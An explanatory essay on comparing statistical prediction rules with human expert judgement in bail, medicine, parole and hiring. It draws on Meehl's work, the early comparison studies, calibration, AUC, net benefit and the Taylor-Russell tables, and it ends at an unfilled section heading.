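# Algorithms against human judgement: how to tell which decides better, and why a prediction need not be perfect to help

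## What is being compared: predictions, decisions and decision systems

Judges, doctors and parole boards make decisions about people that depend on predictions. A statistical rule can often make the same predictions. Such a rule is a fixed procedure, from a tally on a card to a machine-learning model, that always gives the same answer for the same recorded facts. The older method is expert judgement, in which a person weighs the facts informally. Researchers have compared the two for about a century. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) starts the history with the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who in the 1920s scored Illinois prisoners on 21 factors and compared his totals with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. People still disagree about what such comparisons prove, partly because they are often comparing different things.

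In Dane County, Wisconsin, for example, a judge at an arrested person's first court appearance chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which requires a deposit before release. The right choice depends on whether the person, once free, would skip a court date or commit a new crime, which nobody knows yet. In some hearings the judge also receives the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a statistical rule that uses age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. Another formula turns these scores into a recommendation. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed a trial that randomly selected the hearings in which the judge received the PSA.

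A surgeon treating a woman for an ovarian tumour must choose between a conservative and an advanced operation without knowing for certain whether the tumour is malignant. A statistical model called ADNEX estimates the probability that it is. The surgeon's problem has the same form as the judge's, except that the unknown is a present fact rather than a future event. "Prediction" in this literature covers both.

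Not every decision has this form. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, draw the line with two toy cases: a person who sees clouds and wonders whether to carry an umbrella, and a policymaker in a drought who wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. Write π for the payoff, a for the action and Y for the outcome (rain). Then the effect of the action on the payoff has two parts:

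dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂a)

The first term is the direct value of the action, which depends on what Y turns out to be, so estimating it requires a prediction of Y. The second is the value of changing Y, so estimating it requires knowing how the action affects Y. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, so its second term is zero. The first term is zero for a rain dance, whose only value is the rain it might bring.

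Deciding on bail is much like deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Jail is known to prevent flight, and the judge has to predict who would flee. Sentencing is harder because a sentence also serves deterrence and retribution, so a rule that predicts reoffending better than judges do does not necessarily produce better sentences. Legitimate aims that the predicted outcome leaves out, such as these, are called omitted payoffs. They are part of the reason Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) chose to study bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*.

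### From a probability to a decision

To turn a probability into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the level of risk above which the system acts. The threshold depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. A false positive is acting on a case in which the bad outcome would not have happened, such as performing an advanced operation for a benign tumour. A false negative is failing to act on a case in which the bad outcome does happen. Suppose the harm of one false negative is 1 and the harm of one false positive is c, the loss ratio. For a case with risk p, acting has an expected harm of c × (1 − p), and not acting has an expected harm of p. Acting is therefore better when p is greater than c/(1 + c).

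*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies this to ADNEX. Guidance often recommends a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour. In the notation above, c is 1/9. When researchers asked clinicians from several countries, the range of defensible thresholds ran from 5% to 40% (c = 1/19 to c = 2/3). So two surgeons who agree that a woman's risk is 20% could still choose different operations, one advanced and the other conservative.

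The same goes for a strict judge and a lenient one. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes the choice of threshold as normative rather than empirical. This seems right, because better data can improve p, but a court cannot learn from data on defendants how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime.

The formula also assumes that the system can act on everyone above the threshold, and often it can't. A hospital has only so many nurses to answer alerts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients, and that many alerts can wear staff down until they stop responding.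 When capacity is short, it effectively sets the threshold, because staff start with the riskiest case and work down the list until the places run out. In some settings, adding places would do more good than improving the list, a possibility that Liu and colleagues also raise. This can't be seen from any measure of predictive accuracy.

The useful comparison is between whole decision systems. A decision system is everything that turns cases into decisions: the people, any algorithm, the threshold for acting and the capacity to act.

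### One decision-maker, 1,000 cases

Suppose a judge or doctor handles 1,000 cases without an algorithm. In 100 of them, a bad outcome will happen unless someone acts. The judge or doctor flags 200 cases for action, including 50 of those 100.

| | Bad outcome would happen | Bad outcome would not happen | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 50 (true positives) | 150 (false positives) | 200 |
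| Not flagged | 50 (false negatives) | 750 (true negatives) | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The numbers are invented but plausible. The sepsis model flagged a similar share of patients and caught a smaller share of the bad outcomes. A real court could not fill in the whole table, because it never learns what the people it detained would have done if released.

The base rate, the share of all cases in which the bad outcome happens, is 10%. The decision-maker catches half of the bad outcomes, and one flag in four is correct. Overall, the decision-maker is right in 800 cases out of 1,000, but would have been right in 900 by flagging nobody. Plain accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so when the bad outcome is rare, a decision-maker can score well by flagging nobody.

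The loss ratio, c, fixes this by expressing the harm of a false positive as a multiple of the harm of a false negative. The decision-maker's total harm is then 50 + 150c, against 100 for flagging nobody and 900c for flagging everybody. With the surgeons' ratio of 1/9, the decision-maker's harm is about 67 and both blanket policies' is 100, so the judgement is worth having. If a needless intervention is as bad as a missed case (c = 1), the same decision-maker, with the same skill, does 200 units of harm, and flagging nobody would be better. The break-even point between the two is c = 1/3.

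Two other measures describe the predictions without reference to the threshold. Discrimination is how well predictions rank riskier cases above safer ones. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the bad outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cases in the table form 90,000 such pairs. The decision-maker flagged only the bad case in 37,500 of them and only the harmless one in 7,500. The remaining 45,000 are ties, which count half, so the AUC is 0.67. For comparison, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial risk tools with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73.

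Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. If predictions are well calibrated, about 20% of the cases given a 20% risk end badly, and likewise at every other level. If the decision-maker put the risk at 25% for the flagged cases and about 6% for the rest, the estimates would be well calibrated, because 50 of the 200 flagged cases and 50 of the other 800 end badly. An estimate of 60% for the flagged group would be far too high, but the ranking and the AUC would be the same.

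The difference between the two measures can change who gets treated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but even women almost certain to have cancer would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example. Two British models of ten-year heart risk, tested on two million patients, had nearly identical AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual 20% threshold, the model with the slightly higher AUC would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the other, because it overestimated risk.

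### Three questions and three systems

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people tend to confuse when they argue about these tools: whether the algorithm predicts well, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether decisions improve when people receive its advice.

A good AUC shows that the algorithm predicts well, but not whether it predicts better than a judge. It is calculated from the tool's scores and the defendants' later records, and doesn't measure how well a judge would have ranked the same people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the algorithm's prediction as f(X), a function of the recorded facts X, and the judge's as g(X, U, ε). The term U is private information that never reaches the data, such as visible remorse or a gang tattoo. The term ε is noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's manner when it has no bearing on the outcome. Private information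 improves the judge's predictions relative to the algorithm's, while noise and inconsistent weighing of X make them worse. Determining which effect is larger requires evidence about judges, which a tool's AUC doesn't provide.

Even if an algorithm outperforms human judgement, the person who receives its advice may ignore it or overrule it in the wrong cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review a laboratory experiment in which people who received an algorithm's recommendations predicted reoffending more accurately than people who did not, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. Liu and colleagues describe a large employment pilot in which caseworkers had a tool that suggested the best programme for each jobseeker and mostly disregarded it.

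In the Dane County trial, which covered 1,891 first arrests, the judge agreed with the PSA about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but the rate of wrong decisions did not detectably change. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the PSA alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, so the lack of improvement doesn't show that the judge failed to use good advice. These are interim results from around 40% of the trial's cases. A tool that predicts less well than the judge can still help as advice if it errs on different cases and the judge can tell which ones, though the second condition is demanding.

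We therefore need to compare three decision systems: the human alone, the algorithm alone, and the human with the algorithm. Ben-Michael and colleagues score each by its share of false negatives plus c times its share of false positives, which comes to 0.05 + 0.15c for the decision-maker in the table. The ranking of the systems can depend on c, the harm of a false positive relative to that of a false negative. In Dane County, the data favoured the judge alone over the PSA alone if needless cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as harmful as a missed crime. Below that ratio, the overall comparison was inconclusive.

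The label "human alone" can mislead, because it refers to present practice, in which people seldom decide unaided. The New York judges whom Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied already had a recommendation from a six-item checklist. Housing agencies without a predictive model use priority categories that mix several aims. In a courtroom, "algorithm alone" is usually hypothetical, because a judge makes the actual decision and researchers work out what the tool would have decided.

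There are three competing views about which system to prefer. The first is that institutions should follow a statistical rule and rarely let experts depart from it. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* set the terms of the modern debate, held that such a rule will, on average, predict at least as well as an expert when there are few possible outcomes and both use the same recordable facts.

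Another view is that an imperfect rule is worth adopting, even if it makes many errors, when the existing system makes worse ones. This view also means refusing an accurate rule if it would make the system as a whole work less well, for instance by sending staff more alerts than they can handle.

The remaining view is that experts should keep their discretion, because they have information the algorithm lacks and must weigh aims that the predicted outcome leaves out. Recht accepts Meehl's conclusion for the narrow problem Meehl posed, but warns that relying on rules also erodes expertise and takes away judgements that belonged to the expert.

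## The case for statistical rules

Meehl first made his case for statistical rules in a series of lectures in 1947, when many psychologists doubted that they could learn anything about an individual by counting. Recht quotes one of them, Gordon Allport, who argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home doesn't have an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport thought the delinquent was either certain to reoffend or certain not to, and that anyone who knew all the causes could predict which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered this sort of argument by saying that if every patient really is unique, doctors can't learn anything from their earlier patients either.

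Meehl's view was closer to Hill's. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, illustrated it with a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette. The prisoner can choose a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded or a revolver with five loaded. Even though there will be only one shot, the prisoner would be foolish to ignore the odds. Allport may be right that someone who knew every cause could do without frequencies, but parole boards never have that knowledge.

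### Collecting facts and combining them

An expert usually collects facts, for example by interviewing a prisoner or noticing that a patient is withdrawn, and at the same time combines them into a prediction. Meehl's claim is only about the combining, though critics often took him to be defending psychological tests against interviews. As Grove and Meehl point out, people can combine either sort of information by judgement or by formula. A psychologist can form an impression from a set of test scores, and a parole board can put life-history facts into a table. Even a nurse's note that a patient is "uncooperative" can go into a formula.

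People can be good at collecting facts and bad at combining them. Meehl's book describes an example, excerpted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Skilled case readers rated clients on several factors after reading their first interviews, and a crude formula combined the ratings to predict the clients' later progress. On 47 new cases, the formula's predictions correlated with the outcome at 0.52 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The readers' own predictions from the same interviews had no validity, and the readers didn't agree with one another.

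The claim holds only when there are few possible outcomes and the expert and the formula have the same recordable facts. Recht notes that Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions and never proposed doing away with clinicians. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) mentions another ground rule from the 1954 book, that researchers must not give a formula credit for matching chance patterns in the cases they used to build it. For example, the correlation for the formula for the case readers fell from 0.62 on the original cases to 0.52 on the new ones.

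The last condition is to compare both methods by their success rates over many cases. Meehl imagines a clinician who protests that this patient is different, or that this time the clinician feels surer. He replies that someone should count how often the clinician is right when feeling that way, and that we should ignore the protest if the clinician's record is worse than the table's. This is the context of his closing line, "always the actuary will have the final word". Anyone who claims to know when to depart from the formula is making a claim about frequencies, which someone can check. Meehl is not demanding that the formula decide every case, because the check could come out in the expert's favour. Critics raise a separate objection, that scoring by averages fixes the result in advance.

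### The early studies

The book reviewed between 16 and 20 comparisons, depending on how strictly one counts. The oldest was Burgess's. Meehl gave its size as 1,000 parole cases, and Recht uses the same number, but Grove and Meehl correct it to 3,000. They think the slip arose because 1,000 cases came from each of three Illinois prisons. (They also count three psychiatrists, where the book has two.)

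Burgess's 21 factors included the type of offence and whether the man had held a job. He gave each man one point for every favourable factor and added up the points without weighting them. The totals separated the men well at the extremes. According to Recht, only one of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

The comparison with the two psychiatrists is less clear. Their predictions of success on parole were right 85% and 80% of the time, and their predictions of failure 30% and 51% of the time. Meehl's book reports that the tally was right in 76% of its predictions of success and 69% of its predictions of failure, slightly worse than the psychiatrists on successes and much better on failures. Recht, who counts ten or more favourable factors as a prediction of success, reports 86% and 51%, which equals or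 beats both psychiatrists on both measures. Different cut-offs would produce this pattern, because a tally that predicts failure only for men with very low totals will be right more often about failures and less often about successes.

Either way, the psychiatrists had an advantage, because they could call a case doubtful while the tally had to predict every one. Burgess's report doesn't make clear how many cases they left out. All 21 factors were available to the psychiatrists, but nobody knows how many they considered.

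In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin published a test in which the experts had far more information than the rule. It covered 162 students, 73 men and 89 women, who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. To predict each student's first-term grades, a clerk put two numbers, high school rank and a college aptitude score, into an equation derived from an earlier group of students. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, predicted the same grades after interviewing the students. They also had the clerk's two numbers, an interviewer's notes, inventories of vocational interests and personality, further test scores and an eight-page form covering topics from siblings to hobbies.

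For women, the correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.69 for the counsellors and 0.70 for the equation. For men, it was 0.35 and 0.45. Meehl's book reports no significant difference between the methods, while Grove and Meehl call the difference for men significant and put it at 8% of the variance in grades. The book's conclusion seems safer, because a gap of 0.10 between two correlations is small for 73 students. But even a tie counts against the counsellors, because their private information, including the interview, should have put them ahead.

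When the two methods predict equally well, cost also matters. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But formulas aren't always cheaper. Grove and Meehl note that a commercial service for interpreting a personality test could cost more than a clinician who reads the results quickly.

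The most lopsided of these early results came from Wittman, who in 1941 tested a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items ranged from fairly objective ones, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, to highly interpretive ones, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in Freud's sense. Wittman weighted the items by judgement, based on earlier research, and didn't fit the weights to the patients. The psychiatric staff made their own predictions at a conference before treatment began. The table shows the percentage of patients in each outcome group that each method predicted correctly. Grove and Meehl read these figures from Wittman's graph.

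| Outcome | Psychiatrists correct | Scale correct | Number of patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unimproved | 49% | 85% | 139 |
| Slightly improved | 34% | 46% | 31 |
| Improved | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Much improved | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |

When the results are weighted by the number of patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. Grove and Meehl suspect that the true gap was wider, because staff also judged the outcomes at a meeting, and knowing the earlier predictions may have influenced them. Many of the scale's inputs were impressions of the kind psychiatrists form in their ordinary work. So the result directly supports Meehl's distinction, because the psychiatrists' observations were useful but a formula combined them into more accurate predictions than the psychiatrists did.

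Statistical rules did not win every comparison. In 1936 Henry Chauncey, later the president of the Educational Testing Service, compared an equation with three members of the Harvard freshman dean's office at predicting the first-year grades of 100 new students. All four sets of predictions had correlations in the 0.60s with the actual grades. The equation came second, but the sample was too small to tell whether the person who came first was really more accurate.

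Meehl was more cautious about this evidence than his closing line suggests. In all but one of the studies, the statistical predictions were about equal to the clinician's or better, but he wrote that a generalisation as strong as Sarbin's was not yet warranted. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training, reoffending or recovery from a major psychosis. Some tested an equation on the same cases used to set its weights. The studies also gave little information about the clinicians, one of whom was described only as a Bavarian physician. Later reviews, which covered many more studies and subjects, mostly supported his conclusion.

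### Why the best prediction is a rate

Recht shows that something close to Meehl's conclusion follows from the conditions alone, using an argument that the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s. Take N cases. Case i has recorded facts x_i and an outcome y_i, which is 1 if the bad outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster makes a prediction p_i for each case, and a scoring function S(p, y), chosen in advance, assigns a penalty. The forecaster's average penalty is

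S_avg = (1/N) × Σ S(p_i, y_i)

and lower is better.

Under Meehl's conditions the forecaster has only the recorded facts to go on, so two cases with identical facts must receive the same prediction. Now sort the cases into groups with identical facts. Let n_x be the number of cases in the group with facts x, let q_x be the share of them that end badly, and let p_x be the group's prediction. A share q_x of the group incurs the penalty S(p_x, 1), and the rest incur S(p_x, 0). The average penalty is therefore

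S_avg = Σ (n_x/N) × [q_x × S(p_x, 1) + (1 − q_x) × S(p_x, 0)]

where the sum now runs over groups. Each bracket contains the prediction for one group only, so the forecaster can minimise the brackets one at a time. The only thing in a bracket that describes the group's members is q_x. Once someone has chosen the scoring function, the best prediction for a group depends on its outcome rate and nothing else.

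The Brier score, a common measure for probability forecasts, makes this concrete. Its penalty is the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome, S(p, y) = (p − y)². Dropping the subscripts, the bracket becomes

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q). The other part, (p − q)², is zero when p = q, so the best prediction is the group's outcome rate, q.

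Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will break parole. A forecaster who gives each man a 30% risk has an average squared error of 0.21, where lower is better. Giving them all 50% raises the error to 0.25, and giving them all 0% raises it to 0.30. A psychiatrist who gives half the men 10% and the other half 50%, with nothing to tell them apart, can expect an error of 0.25.

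The same reasoning applies to decisions. If the penalties are 1 for a false negative and c for a false positive, the best policy is to act on every group whose rate is above c/(1 + c), the threshold from the previous section.

### What the derivation leaves open

The derivation gives the best possible rule for a given set of facts, and an expert with the same facts can at best match it. But nobody knows the rates q_x before the outcomes occur, so a real rule has to be based on estimates from past cases, and those estimates can be bad.

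Burgess's 21 yes-or-no factors allow more than two million combinations, and he had data on 3,000 men. Most combinations would have had no men in them, so he couldn't simply look up the rate for each. His tally instead grouped men by their total, even when their records were quite different. An expert who knew that one factor mattered far more than the others could, in principle, have beaten it. Recht's claim that statistical rules are more accurate than clinical intuition "almost by definition" holds for the ideal rule, but we need studies like Burgess's to find out whether an actual tally beats an actual psychiatrist.

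Recht recognizes that real rules can fail. They may include too few facts or too many, important data may be missing, and the population may change faster than anyone updates the rule. Medical risk scores go out of date within years but can go unrevised for decades. Grove and Meehl reply that a changing world is also a problem for experts, whose experience comes from past cases too. That seems fair for gradual change, but when a new parole law takes effect, an expert can allow for it the same day, whereas someone has to revise a formula first.

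The derivation also does not cover an expert who has more facts than the rule. Suppose a psychiatrist could interview the 100 prisoners and sort them into 50 men with a 50% risk and 50 with a 10% risk. Predicting those rates would reduce the average penalty from 0.21 to 0.17, which no rule based on the records alone could match. An expert can therefore beat the rule if the extra information is real and the expert uses it well. Sarbin's counsellors had plenty of extra information but gained no visible benefit from it.

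When the expert and the rule have different facts, a study may not show which combines facts better. Dawes and colleagues point out that the conclusion is clear if the rule wins with fewer facts, but not if the expert wins with more, because the rule might have won had it included them. They cite a 1989 study in which an intensive care doctor who had examined the patients made better predictions than APACHE-II, a scoring system that lacked the results of that examination. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival to hospital discharge better than doctors did. The 1989 result therefore doesn't show that doctors combine facts better than formulas. But a hospital that could choose only between the doctor and APACHE-II in 1989 would still have had good reason to prefer the doctor.

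### "We use both"

Many professionals see no need to choose between the two methods, because they use both. Grove and Meehl accept this for research, where a clinician's hunch may suggest a new factor for the formula and statistics may show that the clinician is wrong, but they reject it for individual decisions. Suppose an equation predicts that Jones will do well at dental school, and the admissions committee, looking at the same file, predicts that Jones will do badly. The school can't both admit and reject Jones. When the methods disagree, as they do in a sizeable share of cases in most settings, the decision maker needs to know which is right more often.

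Instead of choosing between a model's prediction and an expert's, a firm could average the two. Dawes and colleagues mention a 1990 business study in which Blattberg and Hoch recommended "50% model and 50% manager", partly because managers had inside information. But a fixed average is also a formula, with the manager's opinion as one of its inputs. A firm that adopts it still uses the expert as a source of information but combines the information by rule, as Meehl recommended.

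Meehl's argument counts against letting the expert look at the rule's prediction and adjust it by feel. A study by Melton, included in Meehl's book, tested this with 14 counsellors and 543 new students. According to Rufus Pollock's extracts, counsellors who knew the equation's prediction tended to be less accurate than the equation alone, although the difference was only borderline significant. The table did help the weaker counsellors, who predicted as well as the good ones once they could use it.

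In 1986, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave people a quiz about who had won a baseball award for most valuable player. They told them, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Always following that rule would have produced 14 correct answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who didn't both averaged fewer than 14, and the knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less often. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tested this mix of rule and judgement in only a few settings.

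## Why an imperfect prediction can still improve decisions

The people who took the baseball quiz knew the rule would be wrong about 30% of the time, and they got fewer answers right because they tried to beat it. A rule for bail or medical care may be wrong much more often about the people it flags, but it can still be worth using because the alternatives lead to errors too.

Of the 1,000 cases in the first table, 100 will end badly unless someone acts. The judge or doctor flagged 200 people and caught 50 of the 100. Suppose an algorithm also flags 200 people but catches 65. The institution could also flag nobody.

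| | Human | Algorithm | Flag nobody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad outcomes caught (true positives) | 50 | 65 | 0 |
| Bad outcomes missed (false negatives) | 50 | 35 | 100 |
| Needless flags (false positives) | 150 | 135 | 0 |
| Harmless cases left alone (true negatives) | 750 | 765 | 900 |
| Share of all cases right | 80% | 83% | 90% |
| Share of flags right | 25% | 32.5% | none made |

The algorithm is wrong in 170 cases and the human in 200, even though the algorithm misses more than a third of the bad outcomes and 135 of the 200 people it flags would have been fine. Switching to the algorithm would prevent 15 more bad outcomes and spare 15 more people a needless intervention. Because it makes fewer errors of both kinds, it is the better choice whatever the loss ratio, c, as long as all errors of the same kind are equally harmful.

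An institution that rejects the algorithm because it makes 170 errors, and keeps its current practice, will make 200 errors. The last column is a harder problem, because flagging nobody produces fewer errors than either the algorithm or the current practice.

### Why most flags are wrong when the outcome is rare

Psychologists can often make accurate statements about patients from the base rate alone. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, therefore argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate does. They complained that published studies almost never reported base rates, so nobody could tell whether most tests met this standard.

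In the example, the algorithm flags 65% of the bad cases (its true-positive rate) and 15% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It is more than four times as likely to flag a bad case as a harmless one, which is fairly good. But for every 1,000 cases, 900 are harmless and 100 are bad, so the algorithm flags 135 harmless cases and 65 bad ones.

To put this generally, let P be the base rate. The share of all cases that the algorithm flags correctly is P × TPR, where TPR is the true-positive rate. The share that it flags wrongly is (1 − P) × FPR, where FPR is the false-positive rate. A flag is right more often than wrong when the first quantity is larger, which means

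P/(1 − P) > FPR/TPR

The left side is the base rate expressed as odds. Here it is 100/900, or 0.11, which is less than the right side, 0.15/0.65, or 0.23, so most of the algorithm's flags are wrong. For most of them to be right, the base rate would have to be above about 19%. For most of the human's flags to be right, it would have to be above 25%. At a base rate of 30%, the algorithm would be right in 65% of its flags with the same two error rates, although it would be no better at telling the cases apart.

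The condition also explains the 90% in the table. Compared with flagging nobody, each correct flag removes an error and each wrong flag adds one, so flagging improves plain accuracy only when more than half of the flags are correct.

Meehl and Rosen noticed that their colleagues tended to treat the probability of a sign given the disorder as if it were the probability of the disorder given the sign. In the example, the same mistake would be to read "the algorithm catches 65% of bad outcomes" as "65% of the people it flags will end badly", when the true figure is half that. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* took up their observation in a later experiment.

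### Counting harm instead of errors

Using plain accuracy means setting c to 1, which few doctors or judges would accept. Flagging with the algorithm beats doing nothing when 65 > 135c, that is, when c is below about 0.48. For the human, c must be below 1/3.

When c is between those two values, only the algorithm is worth using. Suppose a missed case is two and a half times as bad as a needless flag, so that c is 0.4. The human's total harm is then 50 + 60 = 110, which is worse than the 100 from flagging nobody. The algorithm's is 35 + 54 = 89, which is better than flagging nobody. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore determine whether an institution should flag people at all.

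At the other extreme, if a missed case is more than about 22 times as bad as a needless flag, flagging all 1,000 people is better than using the algorithm. These limits apply to a fixed set of 200 flags. If the algorithm produces probabilities, the institution can raise the threshold as c rises and flag only the riskiest few. Flagging those few may still be worthwhile when flagging 200 people is not.

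Medical researchers do the same sum under the name of net benefit. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. The importer needs an exchange rate to subtract the cost from the income. For a medical test, the income is true positives, the cost is false positives, and the exchange rate is the odds at the threshold. Since the threshold is c/(1 + c), those odds are simply c:

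net benefit = (true positives − c × false positives) / number of cases

With the surgeons' ratio of 1/9, the algorithm's net benefit is (65 − 15)/1,000, or 0.05, which is equivalent to catching 50 bad outcomes per 1,000 cases with no needless flags. The human's net benefit is 0.033. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero by definition, and at this ratio so does flagging everybody. Ranking the options from best to worst by net benefit always gives the same order as ranking them by total harm, because total harm in this example is 100 minus 1,000 times the net benefit.

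A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, so readers who disagree about the harms can each look up the result at the threshold they would choose. Vickers and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical model for men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer. One in ten of these men has high-grade cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment, and urologists usually offer all of them a biopsy. The model is far from perfect, with an AUC of 0.79, but it has a higher net benefit than giving everyone a biopsy at every threshold above 2% or 3%. A threshold that low would be hard to defend for a painful procedure that carries a risk of sepsis. At a threshold of 10%, using the model is equivalent to sparing about 40 men in every 100 an unnecessary biopsy without missing any high-grade cancer.

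Doctors have to choose the range of reasonable thresholds before they look at the curve, because how much a patient minds a biopsy doesn't depend on where a model performs well. Vickers and colleagues criticise researchers who find that a model does best between 30% and 40% and then tell patients to use a threshold in that range.

Vickers and colleagues also think it is a mistake to insist on statistical significance before choosing the better option. If records show that one bus route home averages 30 minutes and the other 35, someone in a hurry should take the faster route even if the difference isn't significant. This is persuasive when both options are equally easy to take, but a small, uncertain gain may not be worth the trouble for a hospital that has to buy software and retrain its staff. Vickers and colleagues accept that the effort of collecting data and running a model counts against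 it, and they describe a way to subtract any harm the test itself does.

### How much a weak predictor is worth

Employers faced a similar problem when they began to use tests that predicted job performance only slightly. In 1939, H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables showing what share of new employees would turn out satisfactory. That share depends on the base rate of satisfactory workers, the fraction of applicants the employer hires, and the correlation between test scores and performance.

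A test whose scores have a correlation of 0.15 with performance accounts for only about 2% of the variance in performance, but it can still improve hiring. If 5% of applicants would be satisfactory, an employer who hires the top-scoring 5% will find that 9% of them are satisfactory, compared with 5% if the employer had hired at random, according to the extract in O'Reilly's *The Taylor-Russell Tables*. The employer makes nearly twice as many good hires with the test, even though 91% of the people hired are unsatisfactory.

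The gain shrinks as the employer hires more people. With the same test, 7% of the hires are satisfactory if the employer takes the top 20%. If the employer takes nearly everyone, mostly the same people get jobs with or without the test. A weak predictor is therefore most useful when places are scarce, as when a clinic can offer home visits to only a few of its patients.

*Tests, Decisions and Outcomes*, a teaching text on the tables, adds that the gain is greatest when the base rate is around 50%. If test scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution and the base rate is 50%, about 62% of the top-scoring 5% on the same weak test will be satisfactory. That is a gain of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 when the base rate is 5%. The rise from 5% to 9% is a much larger proportional improvement than the rise from 50% to 62%, but an employer who hires 50 people would care more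 about the percentage points, which amount to six extra good workers at the 50% base rate and two at the 5% base rate.

The tables count each worker as either satisfactory or not. For an employer who cares how good each worker is, the same text gives a formula for the average gain per person hired:

gain = r × z × SD

Here r is the correlation between test scores and performance, z is how far above average the people hired scored (in standard deviations), and SD is the standard deviation of the value of a worker's output. If SD is £10,000 a year and the people hired scored one standard deviation above average, a test with a correlation of 0.5 adds £5,000 a year per person hired, before the cost of testing, and a perfect test would add £10,000.

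So the benefit is proportional to the correlation itself. A test with a correlation of 0.5 gives the employer half the benefit of a perfect test, even though the share of variance explained, a common measure found by squaring the correlation, is only 25%.

### Accepting error to make less of it

Experts often resist imperfect predictions despite their usefulness. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1986 that clinicians and people who favour statistical prediction think about error differently. Clinicians tend to look for causes and to assume, as Allport did, that someone who fully understood a case could have predicted its outcome. People who use the statistical approach accept that some error is unavoidable, and by doing so they make fewer errors overall.

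One of Einhorn's illustrations was probability learning, in which people repeatedly guess which of two events will happen next. Suppose a red light comes on 70% of the time and a green light 30%, in random order. Someone who always guesses red will be right 70% of the time. People often guess red on only about 70% of trials, which makes them right about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). They may be looking for a pattern that would let them get every trial right, whereas always guessing red guarantees being wrong on 30% of trials.

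Looking for a pattern can be reasonable, because there might be one, and the person who always guesses red will never find it. Einhorn described both approaches as gambles. The clinical approach can lead to superstition and an illusion of control, while the statistical approach can lead people to miss opportunities and to believe they can't control events that they could.

In the lights experiment, always guessing the more common light is right 70% of the time. If finding a pattern brings 100% accuracy and failing to find it means 58%, searching is better only when the chance of success is above about 29%. Nobody has found anything close to a perfect pattern in reoffending, so a parole board that looks for one during a hearing is likely to lose accuracy, but a researcher with years to work and thousands of records may have a good enough chance to justify the search.

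Einhorn's other illustration was a formula that gives every factor the same weight, as Burgess's parole tally did. Equal weights are almost certainly wrong, since some factors must matter more than others. But weights estimated from a small number of past cases also contain errors, and these can be worse. Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* had already presented evidence that even equally weighted formulas predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does.

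### Why people expect algorithms to be nearly perfect

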